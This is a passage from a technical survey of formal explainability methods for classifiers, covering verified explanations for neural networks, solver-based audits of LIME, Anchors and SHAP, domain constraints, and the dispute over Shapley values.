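In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) sped up the exact computation and changed the definition for networks on which that computation fails. Modern verifiers calculate ranges and, if these are inconclusive, consider separately the cases where a unit is on and where it is off. Successive questions in the deletion algorithm differ by only one pixel, so their program, FaVeX, starts from the cases it used for the previous question. It also looks for a counterexample by taking the input that came closest to being one in the previous question and changing only the new pixel.

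On a traffic-sign network with 100 units, FaVeX took 30 seconds per explanation, compared with 477 for the halving method of VeriX+ and 688 for testing pixels one by one. Explanations from all three methods averaged 287 pixels. This suggests that the verifier resolved nearly every query, so the explanations probably contain few or no unnecessary pixels. De Palma and colleagues report that such explanations were previously limited to networks with 20 to 60 units.

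The largest network tested has seven layers, 17 million parameters and about 230,000 units. On it, the usual method found no counterexamples, even after several hours per image, so every pixel in the explanation was there only because the verifier had run out of time.

De Palma and colleagues sort the pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved free, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it has not resolved. They let the unresolved pixels vary in all later tests as well, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

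A small breast cancer diagnosis network with nine features shows the effect. The verifier proves that x₁ to x₅ can vary, finds a counterexample for x₆ and runs out of time on x₇. The usual method then fixes x₇, proves that x₈ can vary and runs out of time again on x₉, so its explanation is {x₆, x₇, x₉}. The new method lets x₇ vary and finds counterexamples for both x₈ and x₉. It returns {x₆, x₈, x₉} as the decisive features and x₇ as unknown.

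The four features together are certainly sufficient. But x₈ is unnecessary if x₇ stays fixed, as the first run proved, so a "decisive" feature in this sense is not always one that the explanation needs. The new definition gives up part of the minimality guarantee in exchange for showing which pixels can help to change the class. The results for the largest network are averages over only three images per dataset:

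| Images | Method | Fixed pixels | With a counterexample | Unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (784 pixels) | usual | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 h |
| Digits (784 pixels) | new | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 h |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | usual | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 h |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | new | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

Even the new explanations fix 58 and 72 per cent of the pixels. The network also came from research on training networks that verifiers can prove robust, so an ordinary network with as many units would probably be harder to explain.

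### Regions instead of sets of features

Labbaf and colleagues kept the guarantee over the whole feature space but changed the form of the explanation. A space explanation is a formula over the features, and every input that satisfies it is guaranteed to have the same class as the instance being explained. For the model with the condition 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, one space explanation is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. It covers a triangle that contains the instance (1, 1), whereas the abductive explanation x₁ = 1 covers only an edge of the square of possible inputs.

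Labbaf and colleagues obtain such formulas by Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. They give a solver two statements that cannot both be true:

- The features have the instance's values.
- The input is in the feature space, and the network gives it a different class.

The solver proves that the two statements contradict each other and extracts a third statement, the interpolant, from the proof. The interpolant follows from the first statement, contradicts the second and uses only the variables they share, which are the features. Every input that satisfies the interpolant therefore has the instance's class.

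This takes a single solver call. For a network with 50 hidden units that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, the call took 0.04 seconds. An abductive explanation required 13 calls, took 0.08 seconds and left 38 per cent of the features free. Most of the interpolation methods fixed no feature at a single value. For a digit network with 200 hidden units, an explanation took about ten seconds.

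These formulas can be hard to read. On the heart data, a typical one had 51 conditions. Removing every unnecessary condition could reduce that to about four, but took 17 seconds. The digit network's formulas had at least 209 conditions, and the attempt to shorten them timed out. The interpolation method also matters a great deal, since the most cautious one returned only the instance itself. Space explanations are an advance in coverage for models with about a dozen features, but readers would learn little from hundreds of inequalities about pixels.

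### One wrong class, and networks that explain themselves

For a car, mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, therefore limit the guarantee to one wrong class chosen by the user. Their program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how sensitive the network is to them with respect to that class. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without the wrong class's score reaching the predicted class's score. This takes about ten verifier calls for 1,000 pixels.

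Unlike VeriX, whose explanation consists of pixels that must stay fixed, ViTaX identifies pixels that may change. Its guarantee covers only changes to the pixels it identifies, and a third class could still score higher than the correct one. ViTaX therefore tests for a particular misclassification more than it explains why the network chose its class.

Researchers can also build explanation into the network itself. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. If the range of each small network's output is known, the worst cases of freed features can be added up too, as in naive Bayes. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with these models. Bassan, Eliav and Gur went further in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) by training networks to output short sufficient sets along with their predictions. This avoids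 a long search, but it doesn't prove that the sets are sufficient, so a verifier would still have to check each one.

### How large the networks are

The size of network a method can handle depends heavily on what the method guarantees. The table gives the largest network handled under each guarantee in the work described here, as of late 2026.

| Guarantee | Largest network | Source |
|---|---|---|
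| Abductive explanation over the whole feature space | about 100 units | Gomes and colleagues |
| Region of inputs, over the whole feature space | 200 hidden units | Labbaf and colleagues |
| Sufficient within ε, with little or nothing to spare | 100 units | De Palma and colleagues |
| Sufficient within ε, and no single pixel removable by range calculations | several thousand units | Boumazouza and colleagues |
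| Sufficient within ε, with some pixels unresolved | about 230,000 units | De Palma and colleagues |

The distance limit has thus made it possible to explain much larger networks, but only with explanations that may contain unnecessary features. When every feature in an explanation must be necessary, the maximum network size has barely increased.

None of these experiments involved a language model. The closest models tested were La Malfa and colleagues' text classifiers, which choose between two labels and are far smaller than the image network with 17 million parameters. De Palma and colleagues restrict their method to feedforward networks of rectified linear units and think better verifiers are needed before it can be extended to other architectures. They add that the method may need substantial changes to handle text, because words cannot vary by small amounts as pixels can. Explaining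 a language model would also require a new definition of "the same prediction", since two differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

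## Testing Anchors, LIME and SHAP, and deciding which inputs count

Exact methods can also check explanations that other programs produce. If Anchors names two features as the reason for a prediction, a solver can look for an input with the same values for those features but a different predicted class. From 2019, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and their co-authors ran such checks on LIME, SHAP and Anchors and found counterexamples to most of the explanations. How much this counts against the three tools depends partly on whether the counterexamples could ever occur.

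### Looking for a single counterexample

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested LIME and Anchors on boosted trees. They trained models with 50 trees per class and at most three tests per path on five datasets: adult (incomes in a US census), lending (loans from the website Lending Club), recidivism (people released from prison in North Carolina), compas (criminal defendants scored for their risk of reoffending) and german (German credit applicants). They then explained every distinct instance.

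For each explanation, a solver searched for a counterexample. If it found one, the explanation was incorrect. Otherwise, the deletion algorithm tried to remove features, and if it could remove any, the explanation was redundant. The counterexample search took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

Anchors returns a set of conditions, which a solver can test directly. LIME returns a weight for each feature, so the tester has to decide how many of the top features count as the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues had LIME return as many features as were in an abductive explanation they had already computed for the same instance. In *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020), Ignatiev added results for SHAP but did not state how he turned its scores into a set of features.

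| Dataset | Instances | LIME incorrect | Anchors incorrect | SHAP incorrect | LIME redundant | Anchors redundant | SHAP redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% | 27.8% |
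| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

Anchors did worse than LIME on four of the five datasets, although earlier comparisons had found it more accurate. The length of its explanations accounts for part of the difference. On the German credit data, Anchors used 2.2 features on average, while even the shortest sufficient sets averaged 6.3. LIME was given in advance the number of features a sufficient set could have. Anchors did well on the lending data, where abductive explanations averaged only 1.4 features and it therefore had few to find.

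An example with animals shows how an explanation from Anchors can fail. A small boosted model with seven trees, one for each class of animal, classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors attributes this to the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad has no tail and no venom, so it scores 0.008 for amphibian and −0.044 for reptile.

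Ignatiev and colleagues can also repair such an explanation. They run the deletion algorithm but try to free the features outside Anchors' set first, to keep as much of the original explanation as possible. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation keeps only two of Anchors' four conditions and has six in total: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

The error rates in the table are high partly because the test is stricter than the standard the tools are designed to meet. By default, an anchor has to hold for only 95 per cent of inputs, so one counterexample doesn't invalidate it. LIME and SHAP assign weights to features, and the top few aren't meant to guarantee the prediction. The results show that users should not read these explanations as guarantees, but they don't show how often the explanations are wrong.

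### Counting how often an anchor holds

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested Anchors by its own measure. Its precision is the share of inputs matching a rule that get the same class as the instance. Anchors estimates this share from samples. Narodytska and colleagues calculated it from two counts:

precision = (matching inputs with the instance's class) / (all matching inputs)

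They used binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every unit's output is either 1 or −1. Such a network translates directly into a Boolean formula. Adding the anchor's conditions to the formula leaves only the matching inputs as solutions, and a program called a model counter estimates how many there are. The networks had about 25 units per layer, and their accuracy was 82 per cent on the adult data, 83 per cent on lending and 63 per cent on recidivism.

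The researchers computed anchors for 300 random inputs from each dataset. They counted once over the whole feature space and once over inputs close to the one being explained, which could differ from it in at most half of the features that the anchor did not fix. The table gives the averages that Ignatiev later reported.

| Dataset | Anchors' own estimate | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the instance |
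|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A rule that Anchors rates at 99 per cent precision thus holds for about two thirds of all matching inputs in the adult data. This result is more informative than the share of rules with a counterexample, and less damaging to Anchors. The counts are also estimates. With the settings used, the model counter guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80 per cent confidence. In practice its errors are around 4 per cent, too small to explain the gaps.

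More importantly, the count gives every input the same weight, whereas Anchors does not. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early description of anchors, defines precision as expected accuracy under a probability distribution, and *MAnchors* (2025) uses a distribution tied to the instance being explained. Two correct calculations can therefore give different results. For example, the university anchor {W, E} has a precision of 75 per cent if all applicants are equally likely, but 99 per cent if, among applicants with work experience and a passed exam, only one in a hundred has neither good grades nor a first application.

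### Inputs that cannot occur

Some combinations of feature values are impossible. The adult dataset has separate features for marital status and family relationship, so its feature space includes husbands who have never married. An abductive explanation has to hold for them too, and an anchor is "incorrect" if even one of them matches it but gets a different prediction. A defender of Anchors can fairly reply that the model will never have to classify such a person.

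The auditors accept much of this. Ignatiev writes that his negative results assume explanations should be meaningful over the entire feature space. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues go further in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), acknowledging that formal explanations are unnecessarily long because the solver considers combinations of feature values that can never appear, and that contrastive explanations may rely on meaningless changes. The three researchers who audited boosted trees in 2019 all worked on this paper.

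But the objection does not fully defend the heuristic tools. The explanation of the pit viper fails on the toad, which is a real animal in the training data, so that failure does not depend on an impossible input. Heuristic explainers can also create impossible inputs. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues point out in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* that many of these explainers begin by perturbing the instance, and that changing one feature at random can easily turn a married man into an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues add that attackers can exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs.

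The remedy is to tell the explainer which inputs are possible. Let φ(x) mean that the input x is possible. A set of features A is then sufficient if

∀x ∈ D: [φ(x), and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ A] → κ(x) = c

Suppose no one passes the university's entrance exam without good grades. This rules out four of the sixteen applicants, and the explanations for the applicant with all four features change:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
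|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | {W, G}, {W, E}, {F, E} |
| Contrastive | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} | {W, F}, {W, E}, {E, G} |

Both three-feature explanations lose a feature. {F, E, G} becomes {F, E} because a passed exam now implies good grades. {W, F, E} becomes {W, E} for the same reason, since work experience and good grades are enough for admission. The anchor {W, E} is now fully correct because its only counterexample was an applicant who had passed the exam without good grades. Two contrastive explanations disappear because they require an impossible applicant.

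### Domain constraints

Niku Gorji and Sasha Rubin worked out the theory of such rules in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. They treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. To explain a "yes", it is enough to replace the classifier's formula with "if the input is possible, the classifier outputs yes" and apply existing methods to the new formula. Impossible inputs then count as "yes", so they cannot be counterexamples. To explain a "no", impossible inputs are counted as "no" instead.

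Using "the input is possible, and yes" instead would treat impossible inputs as rejections, which the explanation would then have to rule out. The university applicant would keep {W, G} and {F, E, G} and gain nothing from the rule. Gorji and Rubin prove that their version never makes the shortest explanation longer. A set that is sufficient over the whole feature space stays sufficient when there are fewer inputs to check, so it contains an abductive explanation under the constraint.

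They tried this on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from a head injury. They had data on 6,945 cases and used three quarters of them for training. Age has seven bands, and the tree uses a separate yes/no feature for each, so the constraint says that exactly one of the seven is "yes". Other features with several categories work the same way. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions. Without the constraint, the only abductive explanation has four:

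- The patient is not in age band 6.
- The patient is not in age band 7.
- The motor response is in category 5.
- The pupils are in category 1.

With the constraint, "age band 1" can replace the first two conditions, which leaves three. The new explanation is shorter but no longer covers patients in bands 2 to 5. The longer one is still valid, and Gorji and Rubin return both because choosing between them requires a preference for brevity or generality.

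Constraints can increase the number of explanations without making the shortest ones longer. In a second case, a tree predicts whether player X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. X has all three squares in the top row, and O has two in the bottom row. This position has eight explanations without constraints and eleven if no square can hold both an X and an O. If the players must also take turns, it has 46. One of these is that three particular squares are empty and a fourth holds an O. The rules of the game make this correct, but it doesn't mention any of X's squares. Constraints can therefore make an explanation less informative as well as shorter, because they let one fact replace another.

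### Rules mined from data

In most applications, nobody has written down which inputs are possible, so Yu and colleagues extract rules about this from the training data. They remove the class, pick one feature and predict each of its values from the other features. A MaxSAT solver lists short "if … then" rules that have no exceptions in the data. They repeat this for every feature. In a small sample of the Adult dataset, for example, the method finds that every husband and every wife is married.

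The experiments used 62 datasets, made from 24 originals by dividing numerical features into four, five or six intervals. Limiting rules to five feature values gave an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. The table shows how these rules changed the average size of the smallest explanations for two kinds of model.

| Dataset | Abductive, boosted trees | Contrastive, boosted trees | Abductive, binarized networks | Contrastive, binarized networks |
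|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| compas | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 | 4.40 → 2.79 | 1.19 → 1.30 |
| lending | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 | 4.36 → 2.49 | 1.35 → 1.90 |
| recidivism | 6.04 → 4.04 | 1.17 → 1.67 | 7.01 → 4.01 | 1.42 → 1.82 |

Abductive explanations become shorter and contrastive ones longer. For example, a university applicant has work experience, a passed exam (E) and good grades (G), and has applied before. Without the rule about the exam, her contrastive explanation is {G}, because losing only her good grades would get her rejected. With the rule, she cannot lose her good grades and keep her passed exam, so the explanation grows to {E, G}. The longer explanation is more useful because it describes an applicant who could exist.

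Yu and colleagues also repeated the test of the heuristic tools. This time, for LIME and SHAP, they used the set of all features whose weights support the prediction. The table shows the average share of correct explanations without and with the mined rules. The decision lists are ordered lists of rules, like the dolphin classifier.

| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
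|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

With the mined rules applied, the share of incorrect explanations from Anchors for boosted trees fell from 86 to 27 per cent. About two thirds of these failures therefore depended on inputs that the rules exclude, so the objection about impossible inputs was largely right. For every kind of model, at least a quarter of Anchors' explanations were still incorrect.

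SHAP's high scores are less impressive than they seem, because keeping every feature with a supporting weight can produce a long set, and a longer set is more likely to be sufficient. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct heuristic explanations had many more features than necessary. These figures are also not comparable with those of 2019, when LIME's explanations were limited to the length of an abductive explanation.

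The mined rules are a weak point. On data held back from the mining, the average rule held for about 99 per cent of inputs, but there are many rules. If 2,000 rules each fail for 0.9 per cent of new inputs, the average new input breaks 18 of them. Unless a few unusual inputs account for most of these violations, the rules wrongly exclude many real people as impossible, and the explanations guarantee nothing about those people. The gains in the tables are therefore probably too large.

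Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do badly on held-out data. Their program can also find which rules an explanation depends on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the explanation still holds. A user can then read those few rules and reject an explanation that relies on a false one.

### Redundant explanations

Constraints can also create redundant explanations. The applicant who has applied before has only one abductive explanation, {W, G}, until the rule about the exam adds a second, {W, E}. Everyone who has work experience and a passed exam also has good grades, so {W, G} already covers every case that {W, E} covers.

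Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that the number of such extra explanations can grow exponentially. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 yes/no features, and this feature is "yes" exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. If all 21 are "yes", the natural explanation is the last feature. But any ten of the other features also guarantee the prediction, which adds 184,756 explanations.

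Their solution uses coverage, which is the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains. For the university applicant with all four features, coverage works as follows:

| Explanation | Possible applicants it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {W, G} | 4 | keep |
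| {W, E} | 2, both also covered by {W, G} | discard |
| {F, E} | 2, one of them not covered by {W, G} | keep |

If several explanations cover exactly the same inputs, Cooper and Amgoud remove any that contain unnecessary features and keep one of the rest, which they call a preferred explanation.

This has two drawbacks. Testing whether a set is a coverage-based explanation is among the hardest problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably much harder than testing for an ordinary abductive explanation. Also, the explanation with the widest coverage is not always the shortest. In the head-injury case, this method would keep the explanation with four conditions and discard the one with three. Gorji and Rubin decided against requiring maximum coverage for this reason.

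### Explanations from a sample

All these methods need a logical description of the model, which is unavailable if a company offers only its model's outputs. Cooper and Amgoud define explanations that need only a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them. A set of features is sufficient on a sample if every input in the sample that agrees with the instance on those features gets the same class as the instance. This amounts to the extreme constraint that only inputs in the sample are possible.

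Such explanations are easy to compute. Checking a set takes one pass through the sample, and the deletion algorithm needs one check per feature. With n features and m inputs in the sample, this takes on the order of m × n² steps, or about four million for 10,000 inputs with 20 features. A coverage-based explanation takes longer, on the order of m² × n² steps, but this is still polynomial time. The method doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a large neural network and a short list of rules.

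Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call these explanations "model-agnostic" and describe them as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. The explanations are guaranteed to hold for every input in the sample. Anchors' explanation of the pit viper, for instance, would fail the test if the sample included the toad. But they guarantee nothing about inputs outside the sample, which is also the basic weakness of the heuristic tools.

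Cooper and Amgoud make this weakness precise. They list seven properties that a method of explanation should have. Three of them hold for every method they compare: each decision has an explanation, no explanation is empty, and no explanation violates the constraints. The other four separate the methods:

- **Irreducibility:** no explanation contains an unnecessary feature.
- **Coherence:** no possible input matches explanations of two different classes.
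- **Independence:** the constraints do not make one explanation a special case of another.
- **Non-equivalence:** no two explanations of a decision cover the same inputs.

| Method | Irreducibility | Coherence | Independence | Non-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive, with constraints | yes | yes | no | no |
| Preferred, with constraints | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Abductive, from a sample | yes | no | no | no |
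| Preferred, from a sample | yes | no | yes | yes |

One method satisfies all seven properties, so they do not contradict each other. But every method based on a sample violates coherence. Suppose a sample of animals contains mice and eagles but no platypus. A mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young with milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations fit the sample, but a platypus produces milk and lays eggs, so together they imply that it both is and is not a mammal.

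Marques-Silva made the same complaint about heuristic explainers, arguing that one explanation can fit two different predictions. His objection also applies to the sample-based explanations he now recommends, but only for inputs outside the sample. No input in the sample can match explanations of two different classes, because it would have to belong to both.

A better algorithm could not avoid this problem. Suppose a university considers only work experience and good grades, and the sample contains two applicants: one with both, who got in, and one with neither, who did not. There are three possible ways to explain the rejection, and the sample cannot rule out a model for which each one fails:

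| Explanation of the rejection | What the model might do | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| No work experience | admit an applicant with only good grades | coherence |
| No good grades | admit an applicant with only work experience | coherence |
| Neither | reject both of these applicants | irreducibility |

In the first row, the applicant with only good grades matches both the explanation of the rejection and any explanation of her own admission. The second row has the same conflict. In the third row, lacking work experience is enough for a rejection, so the other condition is unnecessary. Therefore, no method that uses only the sample can guarantee an explanation for every decision together with irreducibility and coherence. Two more queries to the model would resolve the problem here, but with thirty yes/no features there can be a billion inputs left to query.

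## The dispute over Shapley values

The audits of SHAP tested estimated scores, so its defenders could blame the errors on the estimation. In 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised a more basic objection. They computed exact scores on models small enough to allow it and found that a feature that appears in no abductive explanation can outrank a feature that decides the prediction. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the scores are supposed to measure.

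### From cooperative games to SHAP scores

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. A game gives a worth v(S) to every coalition S, meaning every set of players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in worth when she joins. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders. For m players this is

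Sv(i) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without player i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms. Under one of them, a player who never changes any coalition's worth gets nothing.

To explain a prediction, one treats the features as players. A feature joins when we fix it at the instance's value, and the worth of a coalition is the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on those features:

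v(S) = E[κ(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S]

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used this game to explain predictions in 2010, and SHAP has used it since 2017. The worth is the average output over the whole feature space when no feature is fixed, and the prediction when all features are fixed, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average. The average depends on how likely each input is. In this dispute's examples with discrete features, all inputs are assumed to be equally likely.

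### A decisive feature with a score of zero

In 2024 Marques-Silva published a model with three features and these outputs:

| | x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 | x₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, any x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | 9/2 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 0 | 9/4 | 0 |

The instance is (1, 1, 2), with an output of 1/2. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, and fixing the other two features does not. The set {x₁} is therefore the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, so x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant.

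The SHAP scores are computed from the average output for each coalition. With no features fixed, the twelve outputs add up to 39/4, so the average is 13/16.

| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 13/16 |
| x₂ | 5/8 |
| x₃ | 1/4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/4 |
| x₁, alone or with others | 1/2 |

The three features can be fixed in six orders. The next table gives the change in the average at each step, in sixteenths.

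| Order | Fixing x₁ | Fixing x₂ | Fixing x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | −2 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | +4 | −3 | −6 | −5 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | +4 | 0 | −9 | −5 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | +4 | 0 | −9 | −5 |
| Average (the score) | 0 | −1 | −4 | −5 |

The exact scores are 0 for x₁, −1/16 for x₂ and −1/4 for x₃. They sum to −5/16, which is the prediction of 1/2 minus the average of 13/16. The score for x₁ is 0 because its effects cancel. Fixing x₁ first excludes the two large outputs and lowers the average, but fixing it after x₃ excludes the output 0 and raises the average.

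*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains why such mismatches occur in general. Once the fixed features form a sufficient set, fixing another one cannot change the average, so a feature's score comes only from coalitions that are not yet sufficient. In the example, x₂ and x₃ get their entire scores from orders in which they come before x₁.

Marques-Silva's analysis of this model contains a slip. He counts two outputs as the same if they differ by at most 1/2, which would make 0 the same as 1/2. Fixing x₃ at 2 would then guarantee the prediction, so x₃ would be relevant. His conclusion that x₃ is irrelevant is correct if only equal outputs count as the same.

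### How often the two measures disagree

Exact SHAP scores are generally hard to compute, but in 2021 Marcelo Arenas, Pablo Barceló and their co-authors published a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of circuits that can represent decision trees. Researchers could then compare exact scores with explanations. For very small models a table of all inputs is enough, and Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. They report the share of functions for which a problem occurs for at least one input. Each function has sixteen inputs, so the share of inputs is much lower:

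| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

"Outranks" here means having the larger score when one ignores the sign.

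Their main example belongs in the last row. The model outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the input with four zeros, the output is 0 and the only explanation is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. Yet x₁, which is not in the explanation, has a Shapley value of 0.172, larger in magnitude than the −0.120 of each of the other three.

The Shapley values can be defended by considering their signs. Fixing x₁ at 0 keeps an output of 1 possible and so raises the average output, while fixing any of the other features at 0 mostly lowers it. A reader looking for the features that favour an output of 0 would therefore correctly pick the three with negative scores. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x₁ can neither guarantee the prediction nor change it. The signs also would not help in about 1 per cent of inputs, where the irrelevant feature has the same sign as the relevant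 one it outranks.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) looked for the same problem in models published by others and in models they had built themselves from public data. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or 19.7 per cent. For a textbook tree that sorts ripe fruit from unripe, the figure was 82 of 486, or 16.9 per cent. For decision diagrams built from five datasets, it ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the inputs tested. The problem therefore also occurs in models that were not designed to produce it. However, the counts for the two trees cover every combination of feature values, so they do not show how often the problem would occur in practice.

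### What the scores do measure

Readers of the first reports objected that SHAP scores and explanations may measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva report this objection and argue against it, but it is a good one. A SHAP score is a feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. In the example with three features, the output is below average mainly because x₃ is not 1, and only x₃ = 1 allows an output of 9/2 or 9/4. The scores therefore give a sensible answer to someone who wants to know why the output is lower than usual.

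One of the patients in the meningitis tree shows the same thing. He is older than five, lives in a rural area, is not vomiting and has no petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. The tree's positive diagnosis has two abductive explanations, one consisting of his age and area and the other of his age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae appear in neither, so they are irrelevant, but their absence scores −0.143, about three times as much in magnitude as the area or the absence of vomiting, which score 0.045 each. The score is negative because petechiae alone would guarantee a positive diagnosis, so their absence is evidence against the disease, though the other features outweigh it. A doctor might well want to know about this evidence, which no abductive explanation would include.

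The examples do not contradict Shapley's axioms either. The axiom that assigns some players nothing applies only to a feature that never changes the average, and fixing x₂ lowers the average from 13/16 to 5/8. Huang and Marques-Silva instead dispute Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) likewise takes a score of 0 to indicate no contribution. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the 2010 paper never defines "influence", and say they rely on the usual meaning of the word. They are right under that meaning, and many users probably assume that the feature with the largest score is the most important. But they counted disagreements between two definitions and did not measure how many people drew a wrong conclusion.

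They add that irrelevant features never need to change in a minimal adversarial example, so a second standard also supports theirs. This is not independent evidence, because the features that do change form a contrastive explanation, and contrastive explanations use the same features as abductive ones.

Another objection is that the examples are unrepresentative. One can test this on the model with three features by replacing 9/2 and 9/4 with any numbers a and b. The scores become:

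- x₁: 1/4 − (a + 2b)/36
- x₂: (b − a)/36
- x₃: −(a + 2b)/36

The score of x₁ is exactly 0 only if a + 2b = 9, so the most striking part of the example requires careful tuning. If a and b are both 1, x₁ scores 1/6, x₂ scores 0 and x₃ scores −1/12, which is roughly consistent with the explanation. However, x₃ outranks x₁ whenever a + 2b is above 4.5, which requires no tuning.

Some of the other examples are weaker because their outputs are class numbers such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. An average of class numbers means little, so scores based on it mean little too. In 2026, to answer the objection that the scores go wrong only for artificial, step-like models, Létoffé and colleagues described a model with two real-valued features and a continuous output. Again, only x₁ matters to the prediction, yet it scores 0. They constructed this model for the purpose as well.

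Huang and Marques-Silva reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that anyone who disagrees should identify the models for which SHAP scores never mislead. This argument would be decisive if the theory claimed to identify the features that guarantee a prediction. They also considered a variant that compares the instance with a fixed reference input instead of an average. Their first experiments suggested that this variant does worse, but they give no figures.

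Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who use SHAP, acknowledged the criticism in 2025 but defended the tool by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Reassessment would be reasonable where a conclusion depends on how SHAP ranks features for single predictions, but small models on which two definitions give different results cannot show which published conclusions are wrong.

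### A game about sufficient sets

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) kept Shapley's formula and narrowed the criticism to the game, the function that assigns a worth to each coalition of features. Their replacement game assigns 1 to a coalition if it is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise.

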